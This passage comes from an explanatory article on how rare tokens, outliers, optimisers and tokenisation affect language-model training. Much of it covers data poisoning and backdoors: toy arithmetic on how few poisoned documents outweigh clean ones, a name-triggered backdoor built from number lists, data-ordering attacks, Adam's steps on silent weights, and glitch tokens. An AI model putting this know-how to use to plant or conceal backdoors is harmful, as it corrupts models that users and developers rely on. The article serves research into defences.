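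That is direct evidence that surprising tokens can dominate an update and disturb predictions elsewhere. Reducing their dominance raised performance on the puzzles by up to 46.2%. But *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that excluding low-probability tokens from similar training made the model worse, so models seem to learn much of what they need from the same tokens that disturb them most.

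### One odd text and many unrelated prompts

The overlap between hidden states covers only the last layer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the idea to all the weights. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training step on example x changes the model's log-probabilities for another input x′ by approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

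G is the error on the training example, which for cross-entropy is the predicted distribution minus the observed token. K measures how similarly the two inputs depend on the model's weights, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes pairs of examples with K near zero, where learning one hardly affects the other, and contradictory pairs, where learning one lowers the model's confidence in the other. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such effects of one example on another may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with facts from the answer to another.

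In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how the effects of learning a single text spread. They used the Gemini model to help write 1,320 short texts, called Outlandish. Each text ended in one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". Each keyword had 110 texts, ranging from plain facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to words in random order.

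The team inserted one text at a time into the training of a language model, in place of one of the eight examples in each mini-batch, for 20 to 40 mini-batches in a row. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme and calculated what they called the priming score:

priming = average over the prompts of (keyword's probability after training / keyword's probability before)

In one of the texts, vermilion was the colour most often associated with joy. After learning this text, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. A text about a colour had a much smaller effect on prompts about countries or jobs.

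The probability that the model gave the keyword in its original text predicted priming best of the eight measurements that the team made before training. It was a better predictor than the loss on the whole text. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while those above that level caused very little. This held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and Meta's Llama, in both fine-tuning and continued pretraining. It also held among texts that shared a keyword. Those texts were tested with the same prompts, on which the keyword had the same probabilities before training, so the result can't be explained just by rare words having more room to rise.

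The threshold may depend on how long the gradient stays large. The gradient's initial size does not explain it, because the gradient on the keyword's logit is already 0.9 at a probability of 0.1 and only 11% larger, at 0.99999, when the probability is 0.00001. To reach a probability of one half, a keyword starting at 0.1 needs its logit to rise by 2.2 relative to the alternatives, whereas one starting at 0.00001 needs a rise of 11.5. Training has to raise the second logit about five times as far, with the gradient near its maximum for most of the rise, and this may affect predictions in similar contexts throughout.

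Sun and colleagues tested a closely related idea, that some texts cause more priming because the model has to change more to memorise them. Memorisation and priming rose together over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and the team concluded that "the mechanism still eludes us". The gradient formula explains why a surprising keyword has a strong effect on the weights, but not why that effect spreads so far in some cases. Weight updates do seem to matter, because the link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the team put the same text in the prompt and left the weights alone.

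Three exposures, one every 20 mini-batches, were enough to show the link between surprise and priming. But the conditions favoured the odd text, which made up an eighth of every mini-batch it appeared in, a far larger share than a single document has in normal pretraining. The team also trained with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight, so the raw gradient does not translate directly into a change in the weights.

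### Two ways to reduce the spread

The first remedy was to rewrite the text so that the keyword was less surprising. One of the original texts claimed that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The "stepping-stone" version first described the banana as a bright red-orange, then called the colour vermilion. Sun and colleagues applied this to the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original claim.

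The team chose the worst cases, so almost any rewriting might have reduced priming somewhat. But the stepping-stone version reduced it more than either a simple rewording or a text that spelled out the consequences of the claim. This is the study's best evidence that a keyword's low probability helps cause priming, though rewriting a text inevitably changes other things about it.

The second remedy, which the team discovered by accident, modifies the weight changes instead of the text. The team was testing how few of the weight changes a model needs to learn, and found that keeping only the largest 15% preserved both the memory of the text and the priming. Keeping only the next-largest 15% reduced the priming. So they reversed the usual practice, discarding the largest 8% of the changes after 20 mini-batches and keeping the rest. In PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96%. The model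 still largely remembered the text, and its predictions on Wikipedia articles were no worse. Discarding only 4% had a mild effect. Gemma and Llama also showed less priming and still remembered the text.

The method compares changes to individual weights, which is different from discarding the largest gradients. These changes accumulate over mini-batches in which seven of the eight examples were ordinary, and the method can't identify which example caused which change. It would treat a true but surprising fact the same as a false one. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn an odd text under unmodified cross-entropy without spreading it nearly as widely, so the loss function alone doesn't determine how far a surprising token's influence reaches.

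## What happens to an outlier's gradient in a mini-batch?

A language model almost never trains on one surprising text by itself. In the vermilion experiment, the odd text made up an eighth of its mini-batch, but a pretraining mini-batch usually contains hundreds or thousands of sequences, which are stretches of text of a fixed length. The computer averages the gradients of all the sequences and changes the weights once per mini-batch. An outlier's effect therefore depends on the other gradients in the average and on the optimiser, the procedure that turns the average into a change in each weight.

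### What averaging does

The simplest optimiser is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It subtracts a small multiple of the average gradient:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

B is the number of examples in the mini-batch, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A single extreme value can shift an average of gradients by any amount, as it can any other mean. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that when training is spread over many machines that each report a gradient, one faulty machine can set the average to any value. To make the average of n gradients equal some target U, it reports n × U minus the sum of the other gradients. If three machines report 1 and the fourth reports −23, the average is −5.

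A poisoned document is much less powerful, because its author chooses only the text, which the loss function then turns into a gradient. Cross-entropy limits the gradient on the logits to a length of about 1.41 per token, and backpropagation through the rest of the network normally keeps the gradient bounded. One document therefore can't move the average arbitrarily far, but many documents can push it in the same direction.

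### Why dilution is not cancellation

A toy calculation shows how such pushes add up. Suppose training consists of 100,000 mini-batches of 512 sequences, and 250 of these mini-batches contain one poisoned sequence each. Every sequence has a gradient of length one. The poisoned gradients all point in the same direction, while the 51 million clean ones point in random directions in a million-dimensional space. The optimiser is SGD with a constant learning rate, and we measure movement in multiples of that rate.

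Each poisoned sequence adds 1/512 in its own direction. A clean gradient also has a small component along that direction, typically about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, but it is as likely to point backwards as forwards. Random pushes like these mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

poisoned sequences: 250 × 1/512 ≈ 0.49

clean sequences: √51,200,000 × 0.001 × 1/512 ≈ 0.014

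The poison moves the weights about 35 times as far along its direction as the clean data typically do. Averaging divides every gradient, poisoned or clean, by the batch size of 500, so larger mini-batches wouldn't change the ratio. More clean text would reduce it slowly. With a hundred times as much, the random sum of clean gradients would be ten times larger, and the poison would still move the weights 3.5 times as far. This may partly explain why the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

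We can't use the example to estimate how many documents an attack needs, because real poisoned gradients differ from one document to the next and shrink as the model learns the behaviour. Clean gradients are also far from random, because the model learns many of the same things from most texts. If clean gradients varied in only 10,000 effective dimensions, their typical sum would be 0.14.

### When clean examples push back

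The most important assumption in the toy case is that the clean gradients have, on average, no component along the poison's direction. If each clean gradient had a constant component against that direction, equal to only about five millionths of the gradient's length, the 51 million clean sequences would completely cancel the 250 poisoned ones.

In practice, opposition tends to grow as the weights move away from values that suit the clean data. Halder and colleagues derive how far a small share ε of poisoned data shifts the weights once training has settled:

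shift ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the difference between the average poisoned gradient and the average clean gradient. H is the curvature of the loss on clean data, which measures how quickly the clean gradient grows as the weights move. In a direction with curvature λ, the shift is proportional to ε/λ, so the poison moves the weights furthest in the directions where the clean loss has the least curvature.

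Training may end before the weights settle, so in a simplified model of late training, Halder and colleagues replace 1/λ with (1 − e^(−λT))/λ, where T is the training time. When λT is very small, this is roughly T, and the poison accumulates as in the toy case. When λT is 10, the shift is a tenth as large as in the toy case, or about 0.05 learning rates instead of 0.49. The model assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic around the current weights, and how well it describes full pretraining is an open question.

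Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, and every prompt included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, for users with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

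Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German to the task of continuing number lists. The clean lists weaken that link and leave the link between German and the name. The clean examples would be cancelling the part of the gradient that both sets share, while the part specific to "Michael" keeps accumulating. But when poisoned examples were so rare that an average mini-batch contained fewer than one, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor.

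### Outliers that hold each other in place

Unusual examples can have a large influence even when nobody planted them. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained image classifiers and looked for the training examples whose loss changed most in a single step. They found pairs of small groups that share a strong feature but need opposite responses to it. For example, a bright blue background usually means the picture shows a plane, but some pictures with blue backgrounds show other things. A step that lowers the loss on one group raises it by a similar amount on the other.

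Early in training, the network settles into a balance between the two groups. As it becomes more sensitive to the shared feature, each step overshoots the balance point by more than the last, and the two groups' losses alternately rise and fall. The losses on most other examples barely change, so the overall loss looks normal until the swings are large enough to make it spike. Eventually the network relies less on the feature, or the weights jump to a different region.

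The same pattern appears in text, for example between passages where a colon is followed by a new line and passages where it is followed by "the". Mini-batches make the swings less regular, because a batch may contain more of one group than the other. But Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that larger mini-batches may not weaken the effect much. These gradients are large because of consistent features in the data, so averaging over more examples doesn't remove them as it would random noise.

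The researchers identified the groups partly by eye and did not study poisoning, but their work suggests one way a backdoor differs from most natural outliers. Passages with "the" after a colon limit how far passages with a new line there can move the model. The clean data normally contains no such counterpart to an invented trigger. The oscillations don't require cross-entropy, since Rosenfeld and Risteski also observed them in a network that fitted a curve with squared error.

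### Adam and the isolated gradient

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant such as AdamW, which give each weight its own step size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

change in the weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

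The two β values determine how slowly the averages forget. In this formula, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training, when they are still close to their starting value of zero.)

Dividing by √v makes the step depend on how a gradient compares with the weight's recent gradients. If all these gradients were a hundred times smaller, m and √v would shrink by the same factor and the step would stay the same. Kingma and Ba describe an extreme case in which a weight's gradient was zero at every step before the current one. With their recommended settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the weight then moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate in a single step, whereas a normal step is at most about one times the learning rate.

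A common choice for language models is β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values used by Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. From the update rule, we can calculate what happens when a previously silent weight receives one gradient and then none. We ignore ε and the early correction. After k further steps, m is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × g and √v is √0.05 × (√0.95)ᵏ × |g|, so the size of the step in learning rates is

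0.447 × 0.923ᵏ

The steps add up to 0.447 / (1 − 0.923), or about 5.8 learning rates. About half of this movement happens in the first nine steps. The total doesn't depend on the size of g, so a small gradient moves the weight as far as a large one. With β₂ = 0.999, the total is about 32 learning rates.

| Optimiser and weight | Total movement from one isolated gradient, in learning rates | After scaling that example's loss down to a tenth |
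|---|---|---|
| SGD, any weight | g | 0.1 × g |
| Adam, weight whose recent gradients are typically ten times as large as g | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |
| Adam, previously silent weight | 5.8 | 5.8 |

These figures come from arithmetic, and nobody has measured them in a language model. They suggest that a loss function that only scales down the gradients of suspicious examples may do little to protect silent weights. It would have to make those gradients zero, or so small that ε exceeds √v.

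Two things limit this conclusion. First, most weights help process every text, so they are never silent. The most likely exceptions are the weights that represent a rare token in the input, because they receive a gradient only when that token occurs. Second, ε may matter more than its size suggests in a very large model. A gradient of length one, spread evenly over a billion weights and divided by 512, leaves about 0.00000006 on each weight. With the usual ε of 0.00000001, the first step would be about 40% smaller.

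The calculation could also help explain why Souly and colleagues found poisoned examples less efficient when they were packed into fewer mini-batches. Four poisoned examples in one mini-batch would move a silent weight only as far as one would, but if they were spread across widely separated mini-batches, they could move it four times as far.

Experiments provide good evidence that Adam helps models learn rare things. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model with SGD and with Adam. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of all frequencies. They found the same with images of digits. Half of the images belonged to the ten normal classes, with about 5,000 images each, and half to about 10,000 invented classes, with five images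 each. Plain gradient descent learned almost nothing about the invented classes, but Adam learned both halves.

In a simplified case, plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to a class's frequency, while Adam's steps hardly depend on it. Adam's behaviour is useful for language, where rare words together make up much of the text. We can't infer from this what a single outlier does, because each rare class was one of thousands that together formed a large share of the data. A newer optimiser, Muon, may learn rare material even better. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports an advantage on rarely seen associations.

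Clarke and colleagues tested the optimiser's role in poisoning more directly by replacing AdamW with SGD. When they trained adapters for Google's Gemma-3-4b-it this way, the number lists no longer produced a backdoor, so the model never answered in German when a prompt contained the trigger name. In the bird-name experiment, Qwen3-8B still learned the 19th-century persona with SGD, but the persona no longer depended on the name. The poisoned data and the loss function were the same in each comparison, so the optimiser alone can determine whether a backdoor forms.

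### Why clipping the whole batch doesn't cap one example

Developers often limit the length of the averaged gradient to keep training stable. If the average is longer than a threshold τ, the computer shortens it to exactly τ and keeps its direction:

clipped average = average × min(1, τ / length of the average)

Clipping the averaged gradient multiplies every example's contribution by the same factor, so their shares stay the same. Suppose three clean gradients of length 1 point east and an outlier of length 100 points north. Their average is 0.75 east and 25 north. Clipping it to a length of 1 leaves 0.03 east and almost 1 north. The weights move much less, but the outlier still causes nearly all of the movement, and the clean examples have lost most of their effect. A poisoned sequence with a gradient of ordinary size might not trigger the clipping at all. Changing the shares requires per-example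 clipping, which caps the length of each gradient before averaging.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that standard clipping doesn't generally protect a classifier from wrong labels, even when each mini-batch contains only one example. For a simple linear classifier, clipping then acts much like a loss that, like Huber's, grows only linearly once an example fits badly enough. They showed that random label errors can make the best classifier under such a loss no better than guessing, even on data that a line could separate perfectly without those errors. This is a worst case, so clipping may still help with more typical data.

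### The order of the data

Averaging treats all examples in a mini-batch alike, but the order of the mini-batches matters because each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous step. Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and trains with squared error, ½(w − x)², and a learning rate of 0.1. An example with x = 10 moves w to 1, and then an example with x = 0 moves it back to 0.9. In the opposite order, w stays at 0 and then moves to 1.

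*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) uses the general version of this result. To a first approximation, the total movement is the sum of all the gradients at the starting weights, which is the same in any order. The next term is proportional to η² and combines each mini-batch's curvature with the gradients of the mini-batches before it, so it depends on the order. This term accounts for the difference of 0.1 in the example.

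The team trained small image and text classifiers and changed only the order of their data, using the loss on each example to choose a harmful order. Rearranging whole mini-batches reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but had almost no effect on the news classifier. Rearranging individual examples, which also changed the contents of the mini-batches, reduced the image classifiers to random guessing and cut the news classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to as little as 56.5%.

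They even created a backdoor using only unaltered images, so checking each image for tampering would have found nothing. An update depends only on the average gradient, and different sets of examples can produce similar averages. They selected normal images whose average gradient resembled that of images with a trigger. After this training, one classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of test images with the trigger, compared with about 11% after normal training. A different trigger reached only 34%.

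These attacks require control over the training system, which someone who only publishes web pages doesn't have. The models were also tiny by current standards. But the order of the training data can matter without such an attack, as it did for the Llama backdoor.

### When noise makes training collapse

Random noise is less dangerous than a coordinated poison if its gradients cancel out, but large amounts can make training diverge, so that the loss rises and stays high. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding random tokens to clean text while training models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights. They ran each setting from 20 random starts and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

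The type of noise strongly affected how often training diverged. In models with 540 million weights trained with 55% noise, divergence was more common when the random tokens came from a small set. Drawing them from five tokens was much worse than drawing them from the full vocabulary of 200,000. It hardly mattered which five tokens the team chose, even though some sets were extremely common in the clean text and others never appeared in it. Inserting noise between the original tokens caused more divergence than overwriting them.

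The effect of the small set fits the earlier arithmetic, because noise drawn from five tokens repeatedly raises the same few logits, while noise drawn from 200,000 tokens spreads the increases across many. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for why insertion was worse than overwriting.

For the 540-million-weight model, no runs diverged at 30% noise and all did at 70%. Larger models diverged more easily, and adding layers did more harm than widening them. With 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights, 15% of runs diverged at only 5% noise. Even that 5% is about 30,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored, and a diverged run is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

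All of these runs clipped the whole batch's gradient, but this did not prevent the collapses. Many of these involved very large scores in attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token counts. QK-layernorm, which rescales the numbers used to calculate those scores, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-weight model, even at 70% noise. Removing the noise was still better, because even stable runs predicted clean text less well as the share of noise increased.

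## How does tokenisation give rare strings extra weight?

The weights that represent a rare token in the input are the most likely to go unused between poisoned examples. Whether a string has such weights depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser from a smaller sample of text before they train the model. If that sample differs from the training data, the vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in training.

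### How a string gets its own token

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

Suppose the sample contains only "tin" three times, "tan" twice, and "zob", the name of a busy forum user, seven times. When two pairs are equally common, we merge the one that comes first in its word.

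| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | How the words now split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z + o | 7 | zo | t-i-n, t-a-n, zo-b |
| 2 | zo + b | 7 | zob | t-i-n, t-a-n, zob |
| 3 | t + i | 3 | ti | ti-n, t-a-n, zob |
| 4 | ti + n | 3 | tin | tin, t-a-n, zob |

If the developers stop here, the vocabulary has 11 tokens, from seven letters and four merges. The username is a single token, while the ordinary word "tan" still takes three. BPE only counts occurrences, so seven posts by one person matter as much as one post each by seven people.

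Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The token "zo" remains, but the tokeniser now turns every "zob" into one token, so "zo" may never appear again. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a real case in OpenAI's GPT-2 vocabulary, where " TheNitrome" is left over from the username " TheNitromeFan".

A single document can create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for code, published the data used to build their tokeniser, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document, which repeated a long string of placeholder Latin to illustrate the maximum length of variable names in Java. Several tokens related to Swiss German came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. These outliers shaped the model before training began, without any loss function. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's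 count, to make the counting more robust.

BPE merges common pairs first, so its list of merges carries information about which pairs were common in the text it was trained on. *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (Hayase, 2026) used such lists to estimate the mixture of data that several commercial tokenisers were trained on.

Now suppose the developers leave the forum out of the training data, so that "zob" appears in only three documents out of billions. The string keeps its token because the vocabulary is already fixed.

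### Input rows and output rows

A model first looks up each token in a table called the input embedding, which holds one row of numbers for every item in the vocabulary. The row for token t, written eₜ, enters the calculation only where t appears in the text. Its gradient is therefore a sum over those places:

gradient on eₜ = sum of the gradients passed back to each position where t appears

If t does not appear in the mini-batch, the sum is zero. Every prediction, however, adjusts every row of the output weights, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability at every position.

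In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000, a passage of 1,000 tokens produces gradients for at most 1,000 rows of the input embedding matrix but for all 128,000 rows of the output matrix. If a token never occurs in the training data, thousands of small updates still lower its logit. The model therefore learns never to write the token without learning what it means in the input.

The input row of an absent token can still change in two common cases. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step and can pull the row towards zero. Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use one table for both input and output, so the rows of absent tokens do change.

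In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, the input row for "zob" gets all its gradients from the three documents that contain it. If all three describe a cheese, the row will tend to make the model continue as if the text were about cheese. A fourth document that calls zob a poison would supply a quarter of the evidence, whereas one more document about tin would have little effect because millions already mention it. Adam widens the difference by taking large steps on weights whose recent gradients were zero.

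However, the later layers determine what the model does with the row, and other text also trains their weights.

### Counting the loss token by token

Training adds up the loss over tokens, so a document of 2,000 tokens supplies 100 times as many terms as one of 20. A string also supplies more terms when the tokeniser splits it into more pieces. In the toy vocabulary, "tan" supplies three terms and "tin" only one.

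Splitting a string into more tokens does not by itself raise its total loss. If two models give "tan" the same overall probability, its loss is the same whether it is one token or three. But the gradient at the logits can have a length of up to about 1.41 for each token, so three surprising tokens can contribute up to three times as much gradient there as one.

Tokenisation can give a rare string extra weight in one of two ways. If the string has its own token, little other text changes that token's embedding row. A string split into several tokens adds more terms to the loss, but it shares its embedding rows with all other text that contains those tokens.

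Random text shows how large the loss can get. If each token comes with equal chance from a vocabulary of N items, the average loss per token is

−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

When tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of N, a model's average loss is lowest if it gives every token a probability of 1/N, because the probabilities must add up to one. That minimum loss is log N. For a vocabulary of 200,000, even a perfect model therefore has an average loss of 12.2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). A model with a perplexity of 10 on ordinary text has an average loss of 2.3 nats per token. On average, a thousand random tokens therefore add at least 12,200 nats to the total loss, more than five times as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

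That figure overstates their influence. Each random token still produces a gradient of length close to one, but once the model gives every token a probability of 1/N, these gradients average to zero:

average gradient on logit j = pⱼ − 1/N = 0

Once the model treats all tokens as equally likely, it has learned everything there is to learn from the passage, though the loss stays high. Before that point, the gradients share a common direction, towards equal probabilities. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues required this change in the model's predictions after the trigger.

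### The " SolidGoldMagikarp" tokens

In early 2023, two researchers grouped the input embeddings of GPT-2 and a related open model, GPT-J, into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front) and "cloneembedreportprint". When the researchers asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it often replied with evasions, insults or unrelated words, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

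Readers soon traced several of the strings to usernames on a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The names also appeared in the code of a program that maintained the forum's list of top counters. Other strings seem to have come from computer game logs and a Japanese mobile game. By mid-February, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT so that it no longer reacted this way.

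The usernames were probably common in the sample used to build the tokeniser but almost absent from the text used to train the later models. Such strings became known as glitch tokens. The insults attracted a lot of attention, but they probably mean little, because the model was continuing the text from a row of numbers that training had hardly changed.

Glitch tokens are almost the opposite of poisoning, because they show what happens when no documents, or almost none, set a token's meaning. This suggests that a few documents could set it, but the 2023 experiments did not test how many it would take.

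### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo used this mechanism to search for under-trained tokens. In models with separate input and output tables, they looked for input rows close to zero. In models with a single table, they looked for rows that pointed in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused, because training updates the rows of absent tokens in similar ways. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would make a model repeat a normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

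OLMo's developers published its training data, so the method could be checked on that model. The measures tracked how many times each token had occurred, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Testing only the top 2% of tokens found about nine in ten of those found by testing the whole vocabulary.

Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary. The number depended heavily on how well the tokeniser matched the training data, as six models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens show.

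| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed tokens, of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2, reused | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2, reused | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX, built from the model's own training collection | 10 |
| Pythia | GPT-NeoX, built from the same collection | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX, reused | 178 |

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among those confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. These models also differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the mismatch causes the problem.

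*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two later search methods. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of embeddings, and GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain. The paper also reports that, in a small Qwen model, ethically concerning groups of tokens seemed to stand out in the output weights because they had been very common in training, rather than rare.

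The problem persists in 2026. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested every token in ten open models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed at least one test. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, 22,026 tokens failed, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in the original Llama 3 of that size, using a much narrower definition. A model can use a token with the right meaning and still misspell it, because it receives the token as a single unit, not as separate letters.

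Tang and colleagues also provide the best causal evidence that the tokens themselves cause the failures. One model described "fortawesome", a set of icons, as a game about building forts, but answered correctly when the name contained a space. The team therefore kept the text and the model unchanged and searched for a way to split each failing token into normal ones. This repaired 85% of the failures. Undoing only the last merge repaired about 40%, so much of the benefit came from choosing the best split for each token.

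### One inserted date as a shortcut

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested whether a single inserted item could take control of a model during fine-tuning. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the usual way to train an adapter. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a change made from two narrow matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

The rank is the number of columns in B, and it limits how complicated the change can be.

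In the main experiment, the researchers trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, inserting a date into the training reviews of one class. They then inserted dates into all 25,000 test reviews. A model trained without the dates classified 14,003 of these reviews as negative and 10,997 as positive. A model trained with dates in the negative reviews classified 24,686 as negative, while one trained with dates in the positive reviews classified 24,488 as positive.

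The result is striking but provides little evidence about rare examples. Every training review in the chosen class contained a date, so the shortcut appeared in about half of the data and predicted the label perfectly. Any training method that rewards correct labels would favour such a clue. When the team marked only half of the reviews in one class, adding matching items to the test set changed the accuracy of a model with 335 million weights by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

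The inserted "token" was a string such as "2014-09-25", which a tokeniser would normally split into several pieces. When the dates varied, the model learned to react to dates in general. LoRA normally leaves the embedding rows frozen, so the shortcut was probably in later layers. Fine-tuning all the weights also produced shortcuts.

In the thesis *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) reports that a higher rank strengthened the shortcut when there was little inserted text and weakened it when there was a lot. Mateos Salles also reports that models linking images to text resisted such shortcuts, and attributes this to their contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image to its own caption rather than to others. This hints that the choice of loss matters, but those models also differ from language models in their data and design.

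### Does tokenisation cause poisoning?

An attacker who invents a new trigger cannot give it a token of its own, because the vocabulary is already fixed. The tokeniser splits the trigger into familiar pieces, and ordinary text keeps training the embedding rows for those pieces. Only their combination remains rare, and the model has to recognise it in later layers. An embedding row used for just one rare string, like the row for " SolidGoldMagikarp", therefore can't explain most backdoors.

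A trigger does not have to be rare, either. Clarke and colleagues used the name Michael. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request worked far better after post-training than the rare string did. The two attacks differed in other ways, but if rare tokens were the main source of a backdoor's strength, we would expect the rare string to work better.

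Some evidence suggests that tokens affect what a backdoor responds to. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a model trained with a trigger that cited one RFC, a numbered document about internet standards. The backdoor responded to any RFC citation, but not to citations of ISO or NIST standards with the same structure. The shared piece "RFC" seems to have become the trigger. But a model that read whole words might do the same, so the result doesn't show that BPE is responsible. *TokenScanner* (2026) detects backdoors in adapters for image generators by assuming that training concentrates the response on the trigger token, but image generators use text differently from language models.

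Models that read raw bytes would almost eliminate the problem of rare rows, because there are only 256 possible bytes and ordinary multilingual text uses nearly all of them. (Thirteen never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so even a byte vocabulary can contain untrained rows.) But the byte sequence for "zob" would be as rare as before, and a long strange passage would still supply more loss terms than a short one. Switching to bytes after training would not help either. Hayase developed a way to run a finished BPE model as an equivalent byte-level model, which should keep any backdoor the original had learned.

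Souly and colleagues produced backdoors in Pythia, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which use different tokenisers, so the weakness doesn't depend on one particular vocabulary. These experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the tokeniser changes the number of poisoned examples needed. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same poisoned text with different tokenisers to find out. A test that takes less compute would use Tang and colleagues' method to split the trigger differently in a model that already has a backdoor. If the backdoor still worked, the model would have learned the string itself rather than one particular sequence of tokens.

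## Why can an isolated example decide what the model does?

An invented trigger consists of familiar tokens, but the complete trigger may occur only in the poisoned examples. Similarly, in regression, one point far from all the others can largely determine the fitted line.

### Leverage

Suppose we fit a straight line to six points by least squares. Five lie at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with y = 0, and the sixth lies at x = 20 with y = 10. The best line has a slope of 0.54 and reaches y = 9.7 at x = 20, so it almost hits the isolated point.

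The leverage of a point is the amount by which the line moves at that point when the point's own y rises by one. For n points whose x values have the mean x̄, it is

leverage of point i = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

In the example, x̄ is 5 and the sum is 280. The isolated point has a leverage of 1/6 + 225/280 = 0.97, and the point at x = 4 has a leverage of 0.17. Raising the isolated point by 10 therefore raises the line there by 9.7, while raising the point at x = 4 by the same amount raises the line there by only 1.7, because the neighbouring points have not moved.

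Leverage depends only on the x values, so we can't tell from it whether a point is wrong. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) distinguishes good leverage points, which lie far from the other data but close to the line that fits them, from bad ones, which lie far from both. A vertical outlier has an ordinary x and an unusual y.

A bad leverage point can also be hard to notice. The line misses the isolated point by only 0.3, but it misses the points at x = 0 and x = 4 by 1.0 and 1.1. Anyone looking for examples that fit badly would suspect those two first.

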